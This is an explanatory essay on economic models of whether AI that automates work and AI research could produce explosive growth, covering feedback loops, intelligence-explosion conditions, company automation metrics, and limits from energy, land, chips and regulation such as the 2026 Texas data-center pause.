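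Capital can't drive growth alone, because each addition helps less than the last. Davidson gives the example of distributing more and more good laptops around the world. At first people get more done, but eventually there is nobody left to use another laptop. If capital receives 30 percent of income, and the workforce and technology stay the same, doubling capital raises output by only about 23 percent.

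Erdil and Besiroglu use the same argument to answer the objection that electricity and computers left the 2 percent trend unchanged. Those inventions made workers more productive, but no factory could produce more workers. AI that replaces people would change that. Erdil and Besiroglu see three ways it could cause explosive growth: a fast-growing workforce of machines, faster progress in ideas, and a one-time jump in output as automation spreads.

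### Growth without workers

Suppose machines can do everything people do. Twice as many machines can then run twice as many factories and produce twice as much, at least until land or raw materials run short. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory that they revised in 2025, describe growth in such an economy with a short equation. In words:

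growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The saving rate is the share of output that goes into new capital, and depreciation is the share of existing capital that wears out each year.

In the United States today, roughly 20 percent of output goes into new capital, each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. So $100 of capital produces $40, of which $8 goes into new capital. Replacing worn-out capital takes $5 of that, and the remaining $3 gives growth of 3 percent a year. That is slightly less than the average growth of total US GDP since 1870. If population grew half a percent a year, output per person would grow about 2.5 percent.

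Without new workers or ideas, growth in today's economy would stop once capital had roughly doubled, because output per dollar of capital would fall as capital grew. If machines did all the work, growth could continue at 3 percent.

Now suppose a $50,000 machine does $100,000 of work a year and loses 20 percent of its value each year. Savers set aside $20,000 of its yearly output, which buys 0.4 of a new machine. Wear uses up 0.2 of a machine, so the number of machines and their total output both grow 20 percent a year, doubling in less than four years.

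The cost of the machine largely decides the result. The table keeps everything else in this example the same.

| Cost of a machine that does $100,000 of work a year | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0 |
| $91,000 | 2 percent |
| $67,000 | 10 percent |
| $50,000 | 20 percent |
| $40,000 | 30 percent |

The machine that gives 2 percent growth costs little more than twice as much as the one that gives 30 percent, and nobody can yet predict the price of such a machine precisely enough to tell the two cases apart.

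The equation also assumes that people keep saving the same share of income, that factories can build machines as fast as savers can pay for them, and that the price of the machines' work doesn't fall. The last assumption is especially doubtful. If the number of workers, human and machine, doubled while buildings and other equipment stayed the same, output would rise by about 62 percent. The work of one more machine would then be worth $81,000 a year instead of $100,000, and growth in the example would fall from 20 to about 12.5 percent. Building more equipment for the machines to use would keep the price up, but it would also take some of the investment that could have gone into machines.

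Erdil and Besiroglu include this equipment in their own calculation. They ask how cheap an AI worker would have to be for output to grow 30 percent a year without any technological progress, and find

cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. Their estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000, the price of enough computing hardware and electricity to match the human brain, at a best guess of 10^15 operations a second. So AI workers would be just cheap enough.

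That estimate could easily be wrong. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, an AI worker costs $150,000, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth then looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices. They estimate that those prices halve about every two and a half years, so a tenfold drop would take about eight years. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies (an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000), assume that AI software can use computing power as efficiently as the brain does, and ignore wear. If capital lost 30 percent of its value a year, people would have to save about 40 percent of output, as some East Asian countries have done.

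### Cheaper than a worker

Firms would start replacing people long before machines were cheap enough to cause fast growth. If investors want a return of 5 percent, a machine that loses 20 percent of its value a year costs its owner about 25 percent of its price annually. At any price below $400,000, it costs less per year than a worker who earns $100,000. But in the growth equation, machines can sustain growth only if their price is below $100,000.

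At prices between those two, automation has a level effect, meaning that it raises output but not the long-run growth rate. Suppose an economy has 100 people who each produce $100,000 a year, and a machine that can do the same work as one person costs $200,000. If people save 20 percent of output and spend all of it on machines, the number of machines grows until it reaches 100. At that point people save $4 million a year, which is just enough to replace the 20 machines that wear out each year. Output has doubled, but it stops growing unless technology improves.

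A level effect can still be large. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where machines do 90 percent of tasks almost for free and everyone moves to the remaining 10 percent. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, output rises 100-fold. That is about 17 percent growth a year if spread over 30 years, or a little under 5 percent if spread over a century. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, output rises 27-fold, or only 2.7-fold if nobody can change jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than their others. They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could run at most 100 million simulated workers, too few to make labor nearly free.

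Davidson expects growth to accelerate if AI robots can do any task a human worker can, for less money. By the arithmetic above, the machines have to be cheap compared with what they produce, or technology has to keep improving, because being slightly cheaper than human workers is not enough by itself.

Trammell and Korinek show that improving technology can be enough for fast growth even if the machines never get cheaper. Suppose the value of a year's work rises 2 percent annually. After 35 years the $200,000 machine does $200,000 of work a year, enough for machines to begin to sustain growth. After 70 years it does $400,000 of work a year, and the equation gives 20 percent growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that very fast growth is likely at some point if machines that do all work are possible at any price. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that 2 percent growth could last forever,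 but in this example fast growth takes most of a century to arrive.

### Machines that do research

Growth can speed up much sooner if machines also find new ideas. Davidson explains this by imagining a copy of every factory and every worker in it. The copies double output without new inventions, because both sets of factories can use the same designs. If the extra workers also do research, the designs improve and output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

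Davidson expects AI systems that do research to restart the loop that sped up growth in farming societies, because output can pay for more of them. With increasing returns, the growth rate keeps rising instead of settling at a higher level.

Because ideas get harder to find, the loop has to be strong enough to overcome this. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the condition. In the notation of the idea equation, it is

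λ / (1 − φ) + β > 1

where β is the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1 percent more machines and other capital. American data put the first term at about 0.32, so β has to be above 0.68. If machines do all the work and natural resources are plentiful, β is 1 and the economy meets the condition easily. If people still did most of the production, β would be about 0.3, and the loop would be too weak even with machines doing all the research.

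A simple simulation shows how long this can take. Suppose technology raises output per machine by 1 percent a year at first, research effort grows in proportion to the number of machines, and ideas get harder to find at the rate Jones estimates (λ = 1, φ = −2). In the example with the $50,000 machine, growth in the number of machines rises from 20 to about 29 percent a year within a decade. In the example that used today's American values, it rises from 3 to only about 5 percent after 20 years and 8 percent after 40. Even the slower economy eventually grows faster than the old trend, but the difference would be hard to detect in the first ten years.

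How credible this is depends partly on whether larger populations produced more ideas in the past. Davidson cites a test by Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had little contact with one another for thousands of years. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BC. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 120, but the regions also differed in land, crops and animals. A model of this kind by Davidson's colleague David Roodman predicts slower growth than occurred during the Industrial Revolution, which suggests that something besides population contributed.

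Davidson thinks there is a more than one-third chance that AI robots able to do all human work would lead to growth of 30 percent a year. In his view, the economic models point clearly toward explosive growth, but an obstacle they leave out could still prevent it.

### When growth follows computing power

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also advises Anthropic, starts from similar assumptions but finds no runaway growth. In the economy he describes, AI can do any valuable work if it has enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. The economy eventually automates all the "bottleneck" work that output needs to keep growing, such as producing energy and feeding people. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, may stay with people because it doesn't hold back growth.

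In the long run, output in this economy grows exactly as fast as computing power. If AI also does research,

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1 / (1 − φ))

With φ at −2, output grows a third faster than computing power. Growth stays constant as long as the growth of computing power does.

Restrepo and Davidson reach different conclusions mainly because they treat the supply of machines differently. In Davidson's loop, higher output pays for more machines. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so higher output never leads to more chips. If it did, better technology would speed up the growth of computing power, and increasing returns would come back. In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) urge economists to include the production of computing power in their models.

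Restrepo's result rules out runaway growth but still allows fast growth. According to figures he cites, the world's computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29 percent a year. If that pace continued after AI had taken over all bottleneck work and research, output would grow about 40 percent a year. For output to grow only 2 percent a year, computing power would have to grow 1.5 percent a year.

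Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power will keep growing so fast. Microprocessor performance per dollar grew 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 but only 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. The specialized chips that run AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Companies can also buy more chips instead of waiting for better ones. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. But part of that growth came from companies spending more on chips, and that spending can't grow faster than the economy forever.

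### What holds across the models

In nearly every model Trammell and Korinek review, growth rises far above its current rate and labor's share of income falls toward zero if machines can replace people in production and can reproduce themselves at a reasonable cost. This happens even if machines do no research. The effects of automating research alone are much less certain.

An important exception is the case where machines can build other machines but can't replace people in the services consumers want. Suppose the number of machines grows 20 percent a year. If capital's share of income in consumer services stays at 30 percent, consumption grows only about 6 percent a year. If machines are even worse substitutes for people in those services, consumption can grow slowly while the number of machines explodes.

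How much growth speeds up, and when, depends on numbers that nobody knows well, such as the cost and lifespan of the machines. It also depends on the saving rate, which Trammell and Korinek say could rise or fall. The rate would rise if more income went to owners of capital, who save more than workers do, but it might fall if people expected to be much richer soon. Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on whether output pays for more computing power.

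The economist William Nordhaus proposed several signs that explosive growth is approaching, including rapid growth in information technology's share of capital. Trammell and Korinek report that these signs had not appeared in data up to 2025. Davidson considers their absence a reason to doubt that explosive growth will arrive within about twenty years. Trammell and Korinek find it less reassuring, because if research is automated first, the economy might change quickly with little warning.

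### Would machines actually take over the work?

All these results assume that machines *do* the work, which is a stronger claim than that they *can*. That difference is central to *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's coauthor. They discussed what would happen if AI could do most or all human tasks, and defined explosive growth as roughly 20 percent a year for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

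Clancy accepts that machines able to do everything would create a loop between output and ideas, but he doubts that they would take over everything quickly. Robots may not be ready when the software is, and in jobs where nobody has written down how to do the work, an AI system might have to learn at the pace of a human apprentice. He doesn't think any one obstacle would be enough to prevent a fast takeover, but he expects many of them to add up. Industries without these obstacles would make up a shrinking share of the economy because of cost disease. He also points out that people have always had good reasons to automate the most expensive work, yet growth has stayed steady.

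Besiroglu replies, like Jones and Tonetti's critics, that investors would target the remaining bottlenecks and that general AI could take over many tasks at once. He adds that past machines often required costly changes to the rest of a business, and that once machines took over the last bottleneck, the economy could suddenly use all the productivity it had built up elsewhere. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will spread as slowly as older machines did. It is a weaker basis for predicting how fast AI will spread, because his evidence comes mostly from growth in computing power rather than from machines replacing workers.

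Some evidence suggests that cost can delay automation for a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. It found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. General-purpose AI could spread its development cost over far more tasks, so the delay might be much shorter for other kinds of work.

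For physical work, the delay could be permanent. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to essential physical tasks that are very expensive to automate. People can keep doing those tasks forever if computing power eventually stops growing. If it grows without limit, people keep them only if no amount of computing power can do the work.

People might also still be needed to check the machines' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of human verification, rather than the cost of automation, limits growth. In that case, machines could not yet do all the work, since checking is a task too. The economy would be closer to the ones with weak links, however capable AI was at everything else.

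By the end of the debate, Besiroglu considers anything from 25 to 75 percent a reasonable probability for explosive growth, given AI that can match people at all tasks. Clancy remains wary of using economic models so far outside past experience. He trusts them to predict that advanced AI would speed up growth, but not by how much. The table of machine costs supports his caution, since a twofold error in one price can turn a forecast of 2 percent growth into one of more than 20 percent.

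## Would automated AI research speed up the rest of the economy?

AI research may be one of the first kinds of work that machines take over completely, because researchers do nearly all of it on computers. That could happen long before machines can care for patients or rewire houses. AI might then improve very quickly, in an intelligence explosion, but GDP would grow faster only if the improvements were also used in hospitals, factories and building sites.

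### When AI research sustains itself

AI researchers look for methods that achieve the same result with less computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the efficiency of these methods triples every year, so a system that needs $90 million of computing to train today would need $30 million next year. More efficient methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better methods. This loop can still fade out if each round of improvements leads to a smaller one.

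Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop would keep speeding up AI progress without more human researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises 1 percent. In the idea equation's notation, it is λ / (1 − φ), and it is lower when the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third number, they find that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

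The loop then sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent. At that rate, a gain of 0.065 points raises research effort by 1 percent, which raises efficiency by another 1 percent, and so on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

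The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude models improved by 16 points after February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to a compound productivity gain of 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it is getting stronger.

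This conclusion could easily change with better data. Another estimate they cite puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. But if AI has only doubled engineers' productivity, as the highest answers in a METR survey of technical workers suggest, the gain is about 4 percent per point, below both thresholds.

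The test also leaves out the main reasons for today's rapid progress: fast growth in staff and computing power. AI companies can't keep doubling or tripling their staff every year. Automated researchers would first have to make up for slower hiring, so they could contribute a great deal without speeding up AI progress beyond its current pace.

### Efficiency and capability

In simple models of research, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In an example from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

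Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research progress. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labor has to cover more tasks. An intelligence explosion with fixed staff and computing power requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

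For efficiency, the condition is

growth of efficiency / growth of research effort > 1

Tadepalli's main estimates are that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, just above the threshold, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and assumes that AI can do every research task up to that length. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that comes from more computing power, Tadepalli gets a capability ratio of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The threshold is again 1.

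Tadepalli then drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, but that figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency growth affects the result more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. When efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of draws, no explosions occurred, and when it was in the fastest fifth, 85 percent of draws produced one. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation is also sensitive to the rate of efficiency growth.

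Both calculations also largely leave out the computing power that research itself uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. Automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers make up for fewer experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

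Some efficiency gains also appear only in large training runs. If computing power stopped growing, better methods might eventually stop helping. But researchers may have developed methods that need large runs because computing power was growing, and might look for different ones if it stopped.

An acceleration can also be temporary, because some improvements have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed by using the rest. Other methods have improved many times over, so the limit depends on which parts of AI development AI is improving.

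### The companies' own measurements

Anthropic has created an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its own AI, Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates with people in more than 90 percent of the work. It does not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

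That is fast progress, but it is slower than Tadepalli's method would predict. The share of work that Claude did not lead fell by about a quarter in six months, from about 99 to 74 percent. With Tadepalli's numbers, the trend in time horizons would have removed about 70 percent of the remaining human work over the same period. If the index's pace replaces the time-horizon trend in the formula, the capability ratio falls from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is too low for an intelligence explosion. Six months of data from one company can't settle the question, and leading a task is not quite the same as being able to do it. But it may be less certain than Tadepalli's main estimate suggests that capability will improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion.

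The index can also be used to estimate roughly how much AI could be speeding up Anthropic's research. If Claude did unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up 26 percent of the work, and people moved to the other tasks, total research effort would slightly more than double. This assumes an elasticity of substitution between research tasks of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. The gain is smaller in practice because people still supervise the work Claude leads, but Claude's help with much of the other work adds to it.

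Other figures from the companies also support this. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

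The companies reported all of these figures themselves, and most measure how much the companies use AI rather than how much faster their research advances. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. In tests described in the companies' technical reports, AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but they fail most complex debugging problems.

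### How an acceleration could spread

AI learns fastest where it can check results quickly. It can run a program and immediately measure its speed, but testing a new way of organizing a hospital might take a year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve AI research, from broad ones, which increase economic output. AI research can keep accelerating even if only the narrow capabilities improve. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and that it could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software while messier fields barely change.

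Narrow progress could still spread. An AI system that was trying to score better on a test might discover how models can learn new jobs from a few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere. It could also spread through research in other industries, the possibility that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analyze in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

One economic model divides research into sectors that help one another. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let companies run more AI software. Ideas get harder to find in each sector, but automating research can offset this through a technological loop, in which advances in one sector help the others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

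As a simplified example of the technological loop, suppose AI does all research in software and chip design, and 1 percent more research effort eventually improves the technology in either field by 0.6 percent. A 1 percent improvement in software makes AI researchers 1 percent more productive. If only software research benefits, the next improvement is 0.6 percent, the one after that is 0.36 percent, and the loop fades out. The same would happen with chip design alone. But if both fields improve by 1 percent and each improvement makes AI researchers more productive in both fields, research effort rises by about 2 percent. Both technologies then improve by another 1.2 percent, and the improvements keep getting larger.

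If the return in each field is 0.45 instead of 0.6, the next improvement is 0.9 percent, so the technological loop fades out by itself. The economic loop might make up the difference. If the original improvements also raise output enough to pay for 0.3 percent more research, total effort rises by 2.3 percent and the next improvement is 1.035 percent, just enough to keep the process going.

Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. For an economy with many sectors, economists put each sector's effect on every other sector into a table. The table's largest eigenvalue must be above 1 for growth to become explosive.

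Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, assuming full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years.

The result depends on software research being fully automated, which no AI company claims to have achieved, so the six years are not a forecast for 2032. The simulation also relies on recent trends in AI progress, although AI companies made that progress with rapidly growing staff and computing power.

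The 5 percent matters because it connects software to the rest of the economy. If tasks are strong complements, automating a fixed 5 percent of them can't support explosive growth. With σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.5, unlimited AI work on 5 percent of tasks would raise output by at most 11 percent, even if everyone who did those tasks moved to other work. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, which means AI must keep taking over new tasks outside software before the remaining ones hold back growth.

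### Bottlenecks within research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, studies these bottlenecks within research. In his model, AI's effect on a research field depends on how many of the field's tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the other tasks slow the work.

He finds that when machines get slightly better at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress rises in proportion to their share of research spending. If a laboratory spends 20 percent of its budget on AI and other machines, making them all 10 percent better speeds up progress by only about 2 percent. The effect shrinks as the machines keep improving, because of cost disease, but grows when they take over more tasks.

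His formula also shows what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks. The table covers the case where machines start out costing the same as people for the same work and the research budget stays fixed.

| Share of research tasks that machines do infinitely well | Rate of progress, σ = 0.3 | Rate of progress, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1.5 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast |
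| 50 percent | 2.7 times as fast | 4 times as fast |
| 90 percent | 27 times as fast | 100 times as fast |

The gains are large once machines do most of the work, but the share of work they can do may differ widely between fields. To develop a cancer drug, researchers have to identify a mutation, work out the structure of a protein, find a compound that disrupts it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. AI can already predict protein structures well, but it can't make a patient's tumor respond sooner. Software research has few steps that require this kind of waiting, so an AI company could speed up greatly while a drug company using the same AI sped up only a little.

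Like Benjamin Jones, Davidson and colleagues treat the spread of automation as decisive, but they disagree with him about how fast AI will take over research tasks outside software. A field's progress also doesn't stay 27 times as fast forever, because ideas get harder to find. Davidson and colleagues' feedback loops would have to keep adding research effort to offset this.

### Why the forecasts are decades apart

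In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth does not explode this century even if machines eventually do every task. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, it explodes within six years. Part of the difference comes from their starting points. Jones and Tonetti start from today's economy and include the wait for automation, whereas Davidson and colleagues start with software research already automated. Their other assumptions also differ.

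| Assumption | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Machines take over remaining tasks at the pace of past automation, 1.7 percent a year in private business | Complete in software research, 5 percent elsewhere |
| Research | One idea equation for the whole economy | Separate sectors that speed one another up |
| Pace of technology | Past growth in US industries | Recent trends in AI progress |
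| Weak links | A strong brake, with σ at 0.3 | A brake that fast automation can overcome |

The return to research is also much higher in software than in the whole economy, so each new idea in software does much more to help produce the next one. Jones and Tonetti's values imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 26 percent. The central values in the published software estimates that Tadepalli collects imply that doubling effort raises efficiency by between 80 percent and several-fold.

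The starting speed matters even more for the date. In a simple model where growth keeps accelerating, the time until it becomes infinite is

years = 1 / (*x* × initial growth rate)

where *x* is the percentage by which the growth rate rises when technology improves by 1 percent. Suppose *x* is 0.15. If technology triples every year, as AI efficiency does by one estimate, its initial growth rate in logarithms is 1.1, and growth becomes infinite after about six years. If technology starts out growing 1.2 percent a year, like TFP in American business since 1950, the same loop takes more than 500 years. Neither paper makes this calculation, but it shows how models with equally strong feedback can produce very different dates.

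Jones and Tonetti's assumptions better fit the past record of the whole economy, while those of Davidson and colleagues better fit recent developments in software. AI research could speed up greatly while GDP growth stayed near 2 percent for years, if automation in other industries continued at close to its old pace. Anthropic's index can't show whether that pace is changing, because it covers only Anthropic's own research. Similar measurements from drug companies and robot makers would be more informative.

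## Could scarce resources, regulation or human preferences hold growth down?

Even if machines could do every task more cheaply than people, growth might stay low if electricity ran short, governments kept machines out of most work, or customers preferred human workers. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine reasons why widespread automation might not bring growth of 30 percent a year and judge how likely each is to prevent such growth.

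| Objection | Chance that it blocks 30 percent growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation restricts the training or use of AI | 10–33 percent |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33 percent |
| Automation spreads slowly from easy tasks to hard ones | 10–33 percent |
| AI systems are too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33 percent |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33 percent |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10 percent |
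| People prefer goods and services made by people | 1–10 percent |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10 percent |
| The laws of physics limit production | 1–10 percent |

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be between 43 and 91 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu put the overall odds of explosive growth at about even, partly because they expect the objections to be correlated. For example, if advanced AI were very good at solving problems, it would help people get around several obstacles at once.

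Growth would stay near 2 percent only if some obstacle were much stronger than the ones in this table, since the forecast would be wrong even if something held growth down to 10 percent.

### Energy and land

Energy use is far below its final limit. People use about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the sun. If energy use grew with output, it would reach that limit in about 33 years at 30 percent annual growth, or about 440 years at 2 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu use two other estimates of the ratio of absorbed sunlight to energy use, roughly 1,100 and 10,000, which give 27 and 35 years at 30 percent growth.

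Land could run short sooner. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, so they could expand to about 67 times their current area. If built-up land had to grow in proportion to output, 30 percent annual growth would use all the habitable land in 16 years. This would take longer if buildings were taller, and less time if some land were kept for farms and forests.

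Fixed inputs can also slow growth before they run out, because each new machine has less land or energy to work with. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, the feedback between output and ideas can still accelerate growth as long as fixed inputs account for less than about a third of production. Land and natural resources account for much less than that today, although their share would rise if they became scarce.

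An obstacle that nobody has thought of could also hold growth down. The growth rate has risen about thirtyfold since the first farming societies, and one major new obstacle, slower population growth, appeared in that time. From this, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a 40 percent chance that another will appear before the rate rises another tenfold. They settle on a lower figure, partly because growth could still be very fast for a time while machines replaced workers.

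### Power, chips and building time

The supply of electricity is a more immediate problem. Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026) reports that by August 2026 there were requests to connect more than 1,800 projects to the main Texas grid. The requests totaled 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers. The state's record demand, set on July 22, was 91 gigawatts. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told the grid operator, ERCOT, to stop connecting new data centers until it had audited them. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) quotes his reasons, which include affordable energy, a reliable grid and water for local communities.

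Companies will not build everything in that queue. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT provisionally put 66.4 gigawatts of projects in its top tier in September and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from its first study.

But even 66.4 gigawatts could run about 47 million Nvidia H100 chips, which each draw about 0.7 kilowatts, or perhaps 1.4 with cooling and other equipment. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu says that one H100 does roughly as much computing as a human brain. If AI software ever used chips as efficiently as the brain uses its neurons, these projects could support 47 million AI workers, equal to more than a quarter of the American labor force. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1.4 trillion. A shortage of grid connections could delay such a workforce by years, but the shortage would have to last for decades to keep growth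 at 2 percent.

Chips and robots might then become the main limit on growth. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that once AI can do all essential tasks, this equipment will be the slowest-growing essential input, and nearly all income will eventually go to its owners. Factories can make more of it, though, so growth would depend on how fast they could make it.

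Building time slows growth less than one might expect. In a model from Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix, investment becomes working equipment only after an average delay, and

growth × (1 + delay in years × growth) = growth without a delay

If growth would be 30 percent a year without a delay, a one-year delay would lower it to 24 percent, a three-year delay to 19 percent and a ten-year delay to 13 percent. Lowering it to 2 percent would take a 700-year delay. The more doubtful part of the model is its assumption that suppliers can keep expanding as fast as everyone else.

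The best evidence on how fast economies can grow comes from East Asia. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year for decades and reached about 15 percent in its best year. Japan grew nearly as fast from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, and South Korea and Taiwan came close for longer. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that explosive growth, at about 30 percent a year, would be only twice China's best rate, and that AI could help with construction.

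The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to their paper, objects that China started from a much lower base, and that growing so fast is harder from a higher one. China could also copy richer countries' technology, but it still had to build its own roads, housing and power stations, so its record is good evidence about construction. Erdil adds in the interview with Patel that China's labor force did not grow nearly as fast as its capital, whereas AI would let both grow quickly. Construction limits might therefore cap growth somewhere above 10 percent, but it's hard to see why they would hold it at 2 percent.

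### Laws and pauses

Erdil considers regulation the strongest objection to explosive growth. He tells Patel that 10 or even 20 percent would be a reasonable estimate of the chance of effective global restrictions, and mentions human cloning as a technology the world has largely chosen not to pursue. Governments could limit large training runs, which are hard to hide because they need so much computing power. They could also require human supervision in hospitals and courts, or make companies pay for their AI systems' mistakes.

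Licensing could hold growth down more than Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates suggest. Suppose the law reserves a quarter of all tasks for people, machines do the rest almost for free, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third. By the weak-links formula, output rises eightfold if everyone moves into the reserved work, which is about 7 percent a year over 30 years. But a license also restricts who may do the work. If nobody can move into the reserved jobs, output only doubles, which is 2.3 percent a year over the same period.

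Strict licensing could therefore keep growth near 2 percent for a generation if people in the reserved jobs became no more productive. But three quarters of workers would be competing with nearly free machines, which would give them a strong reason to demand entry to the reserved jobs. Their employers and customers would want the same thing.

Competition between countries would add to the pressure. If two economies started at the same size and one grew 2 percent a year while the other grew 10 percent, the second would be four and a half times as large after 20 years, and its military could grow in proportion. Britain tried to protect its lead in the Industrial Revolution by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Erdil and Besiroglu describe how people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, until Britain repealed the bans in the 1840s.

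Restrictions on training would also become harder to enforce as AI methods became more efficient. The slowest pace that Erdil and Besiroglu cite for image recognition is a halving of the necessary computing power every 16 months. Even at that pace, a training run that needs a large data center today would need less than 1 percent of the computing power in ten years. Intelligence can run on very little energy, as it does in the human brain, so a permanent ban might eventually require governments to monitor ordinary computers.

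The pauses of 2026 were much more limited. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. In September it announced a broader pause and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). Anthropic released a new model the same week. These pauses show that a company will sometimes give up speed for safety even without a law, but not that a whole industry would stop for years.

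The Texas restrictions had gaps too. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) lists possible exceptions for data centers that generate all their own power and for about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid. In September, Abbott also stopped state environmental permits for data centers, but the state began issuing them again after eight weeks. One of the first went to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. As of November 28, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the separate pause on grid connections.

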